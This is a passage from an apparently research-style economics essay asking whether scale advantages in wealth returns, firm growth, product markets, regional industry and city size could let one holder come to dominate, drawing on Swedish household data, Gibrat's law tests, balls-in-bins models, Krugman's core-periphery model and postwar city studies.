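In *Rich Pickings?* (2020), Bach, Calvet and Sodini studied the bank accounts, securities, properties and private firms of every Swedish household between 2000 and 2007. Because luck dominates returns over so few years, they estimated each household's expected return from the risks it was taking and the reward that markets had paid for those risks over several decades.

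| Position in the wealth ranking | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected compound return | Unexplained by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th–50th percentile | 4.5 | 13 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 90th–95th percentile | 5.3 | 11 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| 99th–99.5th percentile | 6.6 | 17 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 8.3 | 33 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The figures are yearly percentages for net wealth before tax, and returns are measured above the interest rate on Swedish Treasury bills. The last column is the difference between what households earned and what a passive portfolio with the same risks would have earned. It is close to zero at every wealth level, so there is no sign that the rich were better at choosing investments. The richest 0.01% earned more on average because they kept 62% of their assets in private firms, usually without much diversification.

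Bach and colleagues also found, in 28 years of data on American foundations, that larger foundations earned higher returns and that their greater exposure to the stock market explained the whole difference. The same may be true of the endowments Piketty studied.

The Norwegian and Swedish teams disagree about skill, partly because private firms are hard to value. Fagereng and colleagues, who studied Norway, divided a firm's profits by its value for tax purposes. That value may be well below what a buyer would pay, which would exaggerate the return. When they instead valued private firms using data on listed companies, returns still rose with wealth, though by less at the very top. Bach and colleagues, who studied Sweden, also valued private firms by comparing them with listed ones, which could hide an advantage that only private firms have. The Swedish result seems more convincing for the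 largest fortunes, where private firms matter most.

Even if the whole gap is compensation for risk, it could still count as scale dependence, because people may take more risk when having more money leads them to. To test this, Bach and colleagues compared about 42,000 pairs of adult twins living in separate households. Within pairs, being in the top 0.01% of the wealth ranking rather than the middle was associated with an expected return on assets 4.0 percentage points higher. The gap was 3.9 points when they ignored the twin pairings, so shared genes and upbringing don't explain it. But the test can't fully rule out that the risk-taking came first, since founding a successful company would give a twin both a large fortune and a risky portfolio.

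Risk also makes the average return a poor guide to how a typical fortune grows. A fortune that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but it has shrunk by a quarter. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance. For the top 0.01%, half the variance is more than five percentage points, so their expected compound return is slightly below that of a household in the middle of the wealth distribution.

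Bach and colleagues estimate that the very rich do even worse over a full generation of 36 years. After tax, the compound return averages 2.7 percentage points a year above the Treasury bill rate for households between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and 5.6 points a year below that rate for the top 0.01%.

The rich can still gain share as a group, because a few households with very high returns raise the average. The share of the top 1% of Swedish households rose by 0.32 percentage points a year over the period. A calculation that used each household's actual return, and assumed that all households saved the same amount from wages relative to their wealth, predicted a rise of 0.41 points a year. But the group's membership kept changing, and a household in the top 0.5% had a 39% chance of dropping out within seven years. A rising top share therefore doesn't show that any one owner stays ahead,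 which a finite-time takeover requires.

### Advice, management and private firms

Wealthier people can also spread the cost of managing their money over a larger fortune. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, give the example of someone who could add five percentage points to their return by managing their investments full time. This would bring in another $50 million a year on $1 billion, but only $500 on $10,000, which is less than an ordinary job pays. An investment plan is nonrival, like the designs in Romer's theory, so the plan for the first million dollars also works for the second.

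A fixed cost of investing gives larger fortunes higher returns, but this advantage may nearly disappear among very large fortunes. Suppose good advice costs $50,000 a year. That is 5% of a $1 million fortune, 0.05% of a $100 million fortune and 0.0005% of a $10 billion fortune. Going from $1 million to $100 million saves almost five percentage points a year, while going from $100 million to $10 billion saves only about a twentieth of a point.

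Best and Dogra's model has a similar limit, because people have only so much time to manage money. Its economy usually settles into a state where most people work and own nothing, while a small minority owns all the capital and manages it full time. Wealth shares then stop changing. Making management less rewarding can increase inequality in the long run, since an owner then needs a larger fortune to make full-time management worthwhile. Best and Dogra suggest that cheap index funds could have this effect, but they don't claim to have shown that it happened.

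AI could weaken type dependence without removing scale dependence. Trammell and Patel expect that once AI systems choose the investments, everyone who spends the same amount on advice will get equally good advice. Individual investing talent would then stop mattering, but wealthier owners could still spend more on advice. The size of their advantage depends on whether the extra spending keeps raising returns, which is unclear.

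Trammell and Patel put more weight on access to private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value. Explaining the technology publicly might destroy some of its value. A large investor can afford to investigate, while small investors would pay less for shares in something they can't check. Young firms often grow fastest while still private, so the public misses much of the gain.

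This could become self-reinforcing. Firms accept the costs of going public to reach more investors, but if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to seek money from anyone else. On the other hand, AI might make intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Public companies also own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does of OpenAI, which gives ordinary shareholders some exposure.

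The rise from 8% to 19% shows that small investors are missing a growing part of the economy, but not that this part earns more for the risk involved. In Sweden, private firms had high expected returns for owners at every level of wealth, though slightly lower for the top 0.01% than for poorer owners. Access to deals also seems likely to improve little above some level of wealth, because an investor with $10 billion can already get into most of the deals open to one with $100 billion.

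### From returns to wealth shares

Suppose returns rise by one percentage point with every tenfold increase in wealth, without limit, and owners reinvest everything. A fortune ten times the size of another then grows one percentage point a year faster. The logarithm of the share ratio R grows by 0.43% a year (0.01 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), so it doubles about every 160 years. A ratio of 10:1 becomes 100:1 after 160 years and 10,000:1 after 320. This is the logarithmic case again, so the ratio is finite at every date.

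| Extra return per tenfold wealth | Basis | Time for the logarithm of R to double | Time from 60:40 to 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 points | Norwegian insured deposits | 186 years | 650 years |
| 1 point | Illustration | 160 years | 560 years |
| 1.5 points | University endowments, roughly | 106 years | 370 years |

All three slopes are before tax. If tax reduced the slope for deposits by the same proportion as it did for Norwegian net worth, where the gap fell from 11 points to 8, the doubling time would rise from 186 years to about 250.

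If returns rise by one percentage point for each tenfold increase in wealth, going from a 60:40 split to 99:1 takes longer than the 419 years needed with a constant one-point gap, because the owner of the 60% share starts with an advantage of less than a fifth of a point. Scale dependence of this strength has little effect between people of similar wealth, but a much larger effect between a billionaire and someone with $10,000, whose returns would differ by five points from the start.

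The required growth is also impossible. If the leader starts with a 4% return, its wealth has to grow by a factor of about 10^41 before the split reaches 99:1.

Takeover would have a finite date if returns rose by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in wealth, instead of by the same number of percentage points. Starting from 4%, a one-point slope gives returns of 5%, 6% and 7% after successive tenfold increases. A proportional rule gives 5%, 6.25% and 7.8%, which corresponds to p of about 0.1. Under the proportional rule, the split reaches 99:1 after about 240 years, when the leader's wealth has grown about 670-billion-fold, and the formula for the leader's wealth reaches infinity after 258 years. Household data cover only a few tenfold increases, and returns over that range are so noisy that it would be very hard to tell the two rules apart.

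If automation raises everyone's return, it matters more whether the advantage of size is a fixed number of percentage points or proportional to returns. Higher returns for everyone speed up this kind of divergence only if the advantage grows too. Suppose returns rose from 4% to 40%. If each tenfold increase in wealth still added one percentage point, the logarithm of R, the ratio of the larger fortune to the smaller, would take 160 years to double, as before. If each tenfold increase instead added ten points, the logarithm would double in 16 years, and a 60:40 split would become 99:1 in 56 years.

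Type dependence could shift wealth shares faster within a lifetime. After allowing for wealth, risk and other measured differences, Fagereng and colleagues found lasting differences between people's pre-tax returns, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. A permanent five-point gap would turn a 60:40 split of wealth into 99:1 in 84 years. But each extra point that a father earned was associated with only 0.13 points for his child, so a five-point advantage would shrink to less than 0.7 points in the next generation.

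### How chance concentrates wealth

Wealth can become very concentrated even if larger fortunes don't earn higher returns. Suppose two owners start with 60% and 40% of the total wealth. Their fortunes have the same average growth rate, and the logarithm of each is subject to independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 20%. After a century, there is about an 11% chance that one of them, not necessarily the one who started ahead, has at least 99% of the total. After four centuries, the chance is about 42%.

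The yard-sale model produces the same outcome from fair bets. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed it in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it. When two people trade, one gains a little at the other's expense because someone misjudged a price. A fair coin flip determines who gains, and the amount at stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth.

Suppose two people have 60 and 40 and make fair bets with each other, each time staking 20% of the poorer person's current wealth. If the poorer person wins 8 and then loses 9.6, or loses 8 and then wins 6.4, they end up with 38.4. One win and one loss leave them 4% poorer in either order, even though each bet was fair. The richer person risks a smaller fraction of their own wealth and can survive more losses in a row.

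In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018) describe how inequality in a whole population keeps rising without redistribution until one person owns everything. There is no definite date for this, because the poorer side in the example above typically loses a constant 2% or so per trade, which acts like a fixed gap in growth rates.

The share that someone holds at the end is therefore weak evidence about increasing returns. How often the larger owner wins is better evidence. Because the bets in the two-person game are fair, the owner who starts with 60% of the wealth ends up with all of it 60% of the time. If size also raised the average return, the larger owner would win more often than that.

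Boghosian and colleagues also added such an advantage to the model by biasing the coin towards the richer person in proportion to the difference in wealth, and they included a tax that moves everyone towards the average. Nobody holds a lasting fraction of the total if the bias is weaker than the redistribution, but if it is stronger, one person does and everyone else shares the rest. An earlier version biased the coin by a fixed amount however small the difference in wealth, and the richest person's share jumped from a negligible fraction to everything.

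Wages can also hold back concentration. In *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration*, Astuti (2022) proves that if returns are random and, on average, at least as high for the rich as for the poor, inequality rises towards its maximum unless average labour income grows at least in proportion to average wealth. If full automation made wages negligible compared with wealth, inequality would therefore rise towards its maximum even if everyone had the same expected return. The proof does not limit how long it would take for one owner to hold nearly everything.

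## Whether large firms grow faster than small ones

Much of the wealth of rich households consists of shares in firms, so if large firms grow faster than small ones, their owners should gain share too. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that size makes no difference. Gibrat's law is the claim that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Economists usually test it with a regression:

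growth rate = α + β × ln(size) + chance

The slope β is zero under Gibrat's law and negative if small firms grow faster. A positive own-size exponent p requires a positive β. Growth is then proportional to size^p, so the slope must also get steeper as firms get larger. If a firm with 10 employees grows at 2% a year, a firm with 10,000 should grow at 4% if p is 0.1 and at 63% if p is 0.5.

### Giant firms without an advantage of size

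Chance alone can make firms very unequal in size, as it can with household fortunes. Suppose many firms start with 100 employees each, and every year the logarithm of each firm's size changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest 1% of firms have 18% of all employees after 50 years, 37% after 100 years, and 69% after 200 years.

Real firms are about as unequal as this suggests. Robert Axtell showed in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001) that the number of American firms above a given size is almost inversely proportional to that size, so about a tenth as many firms have more than 1,000 employees as have more than 100. Gibrat's law alone produces a slightly different distribution, the lognormal, but adding a minimum firm size or a steady supply of small new firms can produce the one Axtell found. The existence of a few very large firms among millions of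 tiny ones is therefore not evidence that p is positive.

### Early tests

*Size and Growth of Japanese Plants* reports that by the 1960s, several tests of Gibrat's law had given mixed results but had not convincingly rejected it. With the better data available in the 1980s, Hall (1987) studied publicly traded American manufacturers in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*. She weakly rejected the law for the smaller firms and accepted it for the larger ones. She also found that a firm's growth in one year barely predicted its growth in the next, whereas a firm with a lasting advantage from its size should keep growing faster than average.

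In *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, Evans (1987) studied all the firms in 100 manufacturing industries, including private ones, and found that growth fell with age and with size, though less steeply with size among larger firms. Evans's *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (1987) also found that growth fell with size and age among manufacturers between 1976 and 1982. John Sutton's survey *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997) describes the usual finding as a trade-off in which small firms are less likely to survive but grow faster if they do.

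In these tests, growth rates either showed no trend with firm size or fell as size increased, whereas a takeover requires them to rise. But two biases can make small firms appear to grow faster than they do.

One bias comes from leaving out firms that close. Suppose 100 firms have 10 employees each. Over a year, 50 grow to 12, 25 shrink to 8 and 25 close. The group has lost 20% of its jobs, but the 75 survivors have grown by almost 7%. Large firms rarely close after a bad year, so the data still include their declines. Hall and Evans both corrected for this bias, and their results held up.

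The other bias comes from sorting firms by their size at the start of the period. Two firms might both average 100 employees, with one going from 80 to 120 and the other from 120 to 80. If they are sorted by starting size, the small firm grew by 50% and the large one shrank by a third, although neither firm's typical size has changed. Sorting by final size creates the opposite bias. Sorting by the average of the two years puts both firms in the same class and removes most of the bias.

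### Young firms rather than small ones

Better data on firms' ages showed that most of the growth advantage of small firms came from new firms. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2011) used census records of nearly all American private employers outside farming, with more than 70 million yearly observations of firms between 1992 and 2005.

When firms were sorted by starting size, the smallest grew 18.9 percentage points a year faster than those with at least 10,000 employees. The gap was 6.2 points for firms with 5 to 9 employees, 1.9 points for those with 20 to 49, and less than one point for larger firms. Sorting by average size made the gap much smaller. When Haltiwanger and colleagues compared firms of the same age, they found no systematic link between size and growth. When they also used average size, growth rose with size among firms with up to about 500 employees,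 partly because the smallest firms often close.

Startups explain the difference. Nearly all of them are small, and they can only add jobs in their first year. They have about 3% of all jobs but account for almost 20% of gross job creation. Closures then destroy about 40% of those jobs within five years. The surviving young firms grow faster than older ones, but not quite enough to make up for the closures, so a typical group of startups has about 7% fewer jobs after five years than it began with.

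These estimates make a large p unlikely. If p were 0.5, a firm with 10,000 employees would grow 14 times as fast as one with 50, a 200-fold difference in size. A p of 0.1 is much harder to rule out, because it would raise growth only from 2% to 3.4% over the same range, and the remaining biases could hide a difference that small.

Employment is also an imperfect stand-in for wealth, since a firm can double its profits without hiring anyone. The census study counts only growth within a firm's workplaces, not growth through mergers. Excluding mergers seems right for measuring wealth, because a firm that buys a rival at a fair price gets larger without making its owners richer. But it omits one of the main ways large firms gain market share.

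### A century of rising concentration

Large firms have come to hold a surprisingly large share of the American economy if they have no clear advantage in growth. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitized a century of tax statistics on American corporations and added older records for manufacturing.

| Group and measure | Earlier share | Later share |
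|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of corporations, assets | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1% of corporations, assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Top 1% of corporations, sales | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| 100 largest manufacturers, manufacturing assets | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |

The number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% became a much larger group. That doesn't explain its rising share, since the share of the 5,000 largest businesses rose in a similar way. The tax tables give totals for bands of firms without identifying the firms, so they can't show whether the same ones stayed on top.

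Luck alone could produce a rise of this size. If firm sizes are lognormal, as Gibrat's law implies, raising the top 1%'s share of assets from 70% to 97% in 87 years requires random yearly changes in firm size with a standard deviation of about 33%. The same calculation gives the top 0.1% a share of 41% at the start and 87% at the end, close to the actual 47% and 88%. Changes that large are common among small firms but probably unrealistic for very large ones, and the calculation ignores firms that open or close. It therefore doesn't describe the history of American business well, but it shows that rising concentration is compatible with a p of zero.

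Some evidence suggests that something besides luck raised concentration. Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services and trade. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues found that the timing of the rise in each industry closely matched that of its investment in research and information technology. A large firm can spread the cost of a design or a computer system over more sales, so this looks like an advantage of size. The advantage may not extend to the very largest firms, since Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends.

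David Autor and colleagues offered another explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), arguing that sales have shifted since the 1980s towards the most productive firms in each industry. This resembles type dependence among investors, because a superstar firm can have a better product or better management at any size. Once it reaches the share its productivity can support, that productivity no longer makes it grow faster than its rivals.

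The largest technology companies mostly grew very fast when young and then slowed. Amazon's annual reports show sales rising 13-fold between 2004 and 2014, from $6.9 billion to $89 billion, and then sevenfold over the next decade, to $638 billion. With a positive p, sales should have grown by a larger factor in the second decade. Nvidia is an exception, because it was about 30 years old when demand for AI chips took its yearly sales from $27 billion to $130 billion in two years. But Intel's sales, which had been more than twice Nvidia's, shrank over the same period.

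The AI developer Anthropic, founded in 2021, has been doubling its revenue faster than OpenAI, founded in 2015. Developers with more computing power may well have increasing returns, but a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish the effect of those returns from the rapid growth usual in successful young firms.

The evidence points mainly to a few young firms growing very fast. They then stay large, because large firms seldom close. If large firms grow faster because they are large, the effect is too weak to detect reliably in data on whole firms.

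### Competing products

Size may matter more for a single product. A messaging service is more useful when more people are already on it, so new customers tend to choose the popular one. Eleni Drinea, Alan Frieze and Michael Mitzenmacher proposed the balls-in-bins model, introduced earlier, for this kind of competition. In the model, the chance that a new customer picks a product is proportional to its current number of customers raised to the power 1 + p.

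Suppose one product has 60 customers and its rival has 40, and the next customer picks each with a probability proportional to its customer count raised to some power. If the power is 1, the next customer has a 60% chance of picking the leader. If it is 2, the chance is 69%, and if it is 0.5, the chance is 55%. These small differences lead to very different markets in the long run.

| Power (1 + p) | Long-run split of customers | Does one product lead for good? |
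|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | One product gets all but finitely many | Yes |
| 1 | Lasting shares that depend on early luck | Yes |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Approaches 50:50 | Yes, from some point on |
| 0.5 or less | Approaches 50:50 | No, the lead keeps changing |

The last column comes from a theorem in Oliveira and Spencer's *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (2018). A product can lead permanently without dominating. With a power of 0.8, for example, one product eventually takes a permanent lead, but its share still falls towards half.

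A power of 1 is the model's version of Gibrat's law. If both products start with one customer each, every final split is equally likely. If they start with 60 and 40, the initial leader's final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 50% and 69%. Early luck therefore affects the final split much less when the market is already large.

These results assume that customers arrive one at a time. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, let them arrive in batches, with each customer choosing independently. With a power above 1, one product still gets nearly everyone, provided the batch sizes don't vary too irregularly. But if the total number of customers grows fast enough, faster than exponentially, the other product keeps gaining a few customers forever. With a power of 1, neither product takes over, however fast the batches grow.

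The result changes if all the customers in a batch go to the same product, as when a government or a large company buys for everyone at once. If each batch is a fixed fraction of the existing market, one product ends up with nearly all the customers even when the power is 1. Large contracts can therefore concentrate a market even if size gives no advantage, much as fair bets concentrate wealth in the yard-sale model.

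The original proofs assume that the random waits between customers follow an exponential distribution. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, extended them to many other distributions. One product still gets all but finitely many customers if the waits for each product add up to a finite time, except in special cases where the waits are almost fixed and products can tie.

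### When an early lead decides the winner

The theorem about a 52% lead, mentioned earlier, applies only to markets that are already large. Oliveira proved that with a power above 1, the chance of the leader ever falling back to 51% shrinks faster than any power of the number of customers at the start. The proof doesn't say how many customers are enough. Oliveira and Spencer's method allows a rough calculation of how often the product with 48% ends up winning:

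| Customers when the split is 52:48 | Trailing product wins, p = 0.1 | Trailing product wins, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 170,000 | less than 1 in a billion |

A lead of four is mostly luck and often disappears when there are 100 customers, but it is practically permanent when there are 10,000, even if the advantage of size is weak.

A market that starts with only a few customers can take a long time to produce such a lead. Oliveira showed that the chance that the eventual loser still has, say, 40% of the market when the total reaches n customers is roughly proportional to n^(−p). That chance halves each time the number of customers doubles if p is 1, but only each time the number grows about a thousandfold if p is 0.1.

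The model also assumes that customers never leave and that no better product arrives. Neither assumption fits the market for AI models on OpenRouter, where customers soon leave for newer models. A lead should last longer where customers need to be on the same network.

Even when an early lead decides the winner, that winner may still be far from dominating the market. By the formula for R and G, a leader that starts at 52:48 must increase its number of customers about 1,200-fold to reach 99:1 if p is 1. If p is 0.1, the factor is about 4 × 10^18, which would require far more customers than there are people. So when the advantage of size is weak, a market of 10,000 customers can have an almost certain winner that will never get close to a monopoly. Iyer makes a similar point about companies, whose total wealth may have a ceiling.

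## How trade costs and increasing returns concentrate industry in one region

Regions compete for factories much as products compete for customers, because each new factory can make a region more attractive to the next. Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, modelled two identical regions and found that a small fall in shipping costs can be enough to concentrate all the industry in one of them. The change looks as sudden as the end of a hyperbolic takeover, but it has a different cause, and the losing region keeps a share of income.

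### Krugman's two regions

Each region has the same number of farmers, who can't move. Industrial workers move to wherever their wages buy more. Each manufactured good has a single producer, which needs a fixed amount of labour to start and a constant amount for each unit it makes. Average cost falls as output rises, so each firm makes its good in one region and ships it to the other. Part of every shipment is lost on the way, while food costs nothing to ship.

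Three numbers decide where industry goes:

- μ is the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods.
- ε measures how easily customers switch between those goods. If a firm raises its price by 1%, it sells about ε% less. A low ε also means strong economies of scale, because a firm's average cost in equilibrium is ε/(ε − 1) times its marginal cost.
- τ is the trade cost, the number of units a firm must ship for one to arrive.

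If a few workers move from the west to the east, the eastern market grows, because workers are also customers. Firms there can then sell more without paying for shipping, which lets them pay higher wages. Living in the east also gets cheaper, because the region now makes more of its own goods. Both effects attract more workers.

Demand from farmers works against this concentration. Farmers in the west still buy manufactured goods, but fewer firms are nearby to supply them. A firm that stays in the west faces little competition for these customers, as long as shipping costs keep eastern goods expensive.

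Krugman suggests that this is roughly what kept American industry dispersed in the early nineteenth century, when small towns served the farms around them. Mass production, railways and higher spending on manufactured goods then made industry less tied to farmland, and it concentrated in a manufacturing belt.

### The break point and the sustain point

The break point is the trade cost below which an even split becomes unstable, so that if a few workers move, the rest follow. Currie and Kubin (2003), in *Chaos in the Core-Periphery Model*, give the formula

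τ = [(1 + μ)(ε(1 + μ) − 1) / ((1 − μ)(ε(1 − μ) − 1))]^(1/(ε − 1))

The sustain point is the trade cost below which industry stays concentrated once it is all in one region. It is the solution above 1 of

½(1 + μ) × τ^(1 − ε − εμ) + ½(1 − μ) × τ^(ε − 1 − εμ) = 1

If people spend 40% of their income on manufactured goods and ε is 5, the break point is 1.63 and the sustain point is 1.81.

The second equation comes from asking whether a single firm could succeed in a region with no other industry. Suppose all industry is in the east and one firm opens in the west. Its workers have to import almost everything they buy except food, so they need higher wages to live as well as eastern workers. The firm can afford to pay more than eastern firms because western farmers can buy its goods without paying for shipping. Industry stays concentrated in the east if the firm can't afford the extra wage its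 workers need.

| Trade cost (τ) | Extra wage western workers need | Extra wage a lone western firm can pay | Full concentration | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 37% | Unstable | Stable |
| 1.75 | 25% | 24% | Stable | Stable |
| 1.5 | 18% | 11% | Stable | Unstable |

Suppose the trade cost starts at 2 and gradually falls. Industry stays evenly split down to 1.63. A further fall to 1.6 makes the even split unstable, and all the industry moves to whichever region is slightly ahead. If the trade cost then rises to 1.75, nothing moves back, because full concentration is also stable at that level. Industry returns to the other region only if the trade cost rises above 1.81. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the economy's history as well as on current conditions.

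Industry concentrates in one region at any trade cost if ε(1 − μ) is below 1. With μ at 40%, ε must be below 1.67, which means a firm's average cost is more than 2.5 times its marginal cost. In the example above, where ε is 5, average cost is just 25% higher than marginal cost, and the condition would hold only if people spent more than 80% of their income on manufactured goods.

### How this differs from hyperbolic growth

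Krugman's model has a fixed total number of workers and a fixed number of firms. Nothing grows towards infinity, and the model does not involve the own-size exponent p. Industry concentrates abruptly because the trade cost crosses a threshold, and the speed of concentration then depends on how quickly people move.

Migration doesn't empty a region by a definite date either. In Currie and Kubin's version, the number of people who move is proportional to the product of the two regions' workforces and to the logarithm of the ratio of their real wages. If migration is continuous, the ratio between the workforces grows at a percentage rate proportional to that logarithm. As the west empties, the wage gap approaches a constant, about 6% when the trade cost is 1.5. The workforce ratio then grows exponentially, as it would with any constant gap in growth rates.

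The leading region's share of income also stops well short of 100%, because the farmers stay where they are. When all the industry is in the east, the ratio of eastern to western income is (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the share of income spent on goods whose producers can move. With μ at 40%, an even split of income becomes 70:30. Reaching 99:1 would require a μ of 98%. A region's loss of income doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer, since workers who leave take their earning power with them. The western farmers do lose, however, because they now have to import all their manufactured goods.

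The sudden, irreversible switch depends on fairly specific assumptions. Krugman's model assumes that people always spend the same fraction of their income on manufactured goods. Pflüger and Suedekum (2007), in *On Pitchforks and Tomahawks*, let that fraction respond to prices and found that the shift becomes smooth and easy to reverse for a wide range of parameters. Currie and Kubin had workers move once per period instead of continuously. Workers can then overshoot, and the regions' shares may cycle or fluctuate chaotically while both regions keep some industry.

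*The rise and fall of regional inequalities* (Puga, 1996) found that industry concentrates at intermediate trade costs, and that migration strengthens this tendency. If workers can't move, low trade costs eventually spread industry out again, because firms leave for places with lower wages. This is probably closer to what happens between countries, where borders restrict migration. In *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024), cheaper transport can either concentrate industry or spread it out, depending on the modelling assumptions, but rising productivity reliably widens regional gaps by moving spending from food to manufactured goods.

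### Japanese cities after the war

If places are often close to a tipping point, a large temporary shock should sometimes change their relative sizes permanently. The bombing of Japan in the Second World War is a severe test of this prediction. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), followed 303 Japanese cities and used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing on population. A city that grew ten percentage points less between 1940 and 1947 because of the bombing typically grew about ten points more between 1947 and 1960. After allowing for prewar growth, they found that cities had recovered about three quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965.

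Many of those who came back were refugees, so the recovery could reflect attachment to their home cities more than the cities' economic advantages. That explanation works less well for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, according to figures the study describes as too low. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

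*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), a follow-up by Davis and Weinstein, covered 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries. They found that cities usually recovered their share of manufacturing as well as their population. They found no support for the idea that a shock can move a city to a different stable size.

This is strong evidence that city sizes are not fragile, but weaker evidence against increasing returns. In the example with a trade cost of 1.5, the core recovers from any shock that leaves it with more than half of the industrial workers. The bombing may not have been large enough to push cities past that threshold. People may also have returned because they expected others to. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of individual blocks in Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years,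 and that measurable natural advantages did not explain its recovery.

Davis and Weinstein also compared population densities across 39 Japanese regions over 8,000 years. Most of the regions that were densest in 725 were still among the densest in 1998, which suggests lasting advantages such as rivers, coasts and flat land. But industrialization made the differences larger. The five largest regions' share of the population rose from 18% in 1872 to 41% in 1998. Davis and Weinstein conclude that geography determines which regions are densest and that increasing returns help determine how much denser they are. If increasing returns caused the whole rise, the process took more than a century.

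### A new border in Germany

The division of Germany changed access to markets for four decades. Redding and Sturm (2008), in *The Costs of Remoteness*, compared 20 West German cities within 75 kilometres of the new East German border with 99 cities further away. Both groups had grown at similar rates before the war. During the division, the population of the border cities grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the other cities. Over 40 years, this difference compounds to a loss of about a quarter of the border cities' relative size, though Redding and Sturm put the loss at around a third.

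The effect was more than twice as large in small cities as in large ones, as the theory predicts, because small cities depend more on customers elsewhere. War damage, declining industries and fear of another war didn't account for the result. So access to markets affects where people live, but the border cities declined gradually, and fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, rather than collapsing after crossing a threshold.

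After reunification in 1990, the border cities' relative growth improved by only about 0.13 points a year up to 2002, too little to distinguish from chance. Hysteresis could explain the weak recovery, but so could the fact that reunification was a much smaller change than division. It was smaller because East German output per person was little more than a third of West Germany's in 1990, and because the government withdrew its subsidies to the border region by 1994. Ten years of data are too few to tell these explanations apart.

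Airports give a clearer German example of hysteresis. Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf found in 2011 that Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country was divided and did not move back after reunification. A hub has large fixed costs, and each extra route makes its other routes more useful, so increasing returns are probably much stronger at a hub than in a whole city.

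### Towns that outlived their purpose

Many North American towns grew up at portages, where rapids or falls forced traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland. Richmond, Virginia, began at the falls of the James River, where ocean-going ships met the smaller boats bringing tobacco from inland. Canals and railways made these stops unnecessary during the nineteenth century.

In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) found that the portage towns didn't shrink relative to other places that had been equally dense. In the southeastern United States, nearly every point where a river crosses the fall line still has a city of some size. Cities with more land upstream, and therefore more historical trade, are denser today.

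Old buildings probably don't explain why people stayed, because only a small fraction of the current housing dates from the portage era, a smaller fraction than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin think a better explanation is that people want to live near other people and don't much mind which of several similar sites they choose. Portage led people to settle at one of these sites, and they later had no reason to move to another.

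This is the best evidence of path dependence in the three studies. It is compatible with the Japanese results because Japan's geography varies more than that of the American Midwest and coastal South, so natural advantages may matter more in Japan and history less. But the American towns with an early lead kept their positions without absorbing the others. Philadelphia, Washington and Richmond all began at the falls and are still large cities.

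### Urban scaling

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that output rises as population to the power of about 1.15. A city with twice the population therefore produces about 11% more per person. The exponent was 1.12 for wages in American cities and 1.27 for patents.

They combined this with a simple growth equation in which a city spends part of its output on upkeep and the rest on adding people. If N is the population, u is upkeep per person, v is the cost of adding a person and b is a constant, then

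dN/dt = (bN^β − uN) / v

When β is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep, the formula for population reaches infinity at a finite date. Bettencourt and colleagues expect a city to run short of resources before then unless a major innovation resets the process. Each reset leads to faster growth, so the next innovation has to come sooner.

Without upkeep, this is the own-size law with p equal to β − 1, or about 0.15. A city initially growing at 2% a year would reach infinite size after 333 years. Before two such cities could go from a 60:40 split to 99:1, the larger would have to grow about 100-million-fold, from 6 million people to 600 trillion, for example. Heavy upkeep would reduce the growth required, because it slows both cities without changing the gap between their growth rates. Even so, a city would run out of people to attract long before an advantage this weak could produce a takeover.

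A comparison between cities in one year also doesn't show what happens to a single city as it grows. Productive cities attract people, and educated workers tend to move to large cities, so part of the 11% may come from who lives there.

The exponent also depends on how a city's boundary is drawn. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales using many thresholds for population density and commuting. Most quantities they measured rose roughly in proportion to population under any definition. Where the relationship wasn't proportional, the exponent varied considerably with the choice of boundary. If β is 1, p is zero and the growth equation has no singularity.

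## Whether rich and poor economies converge

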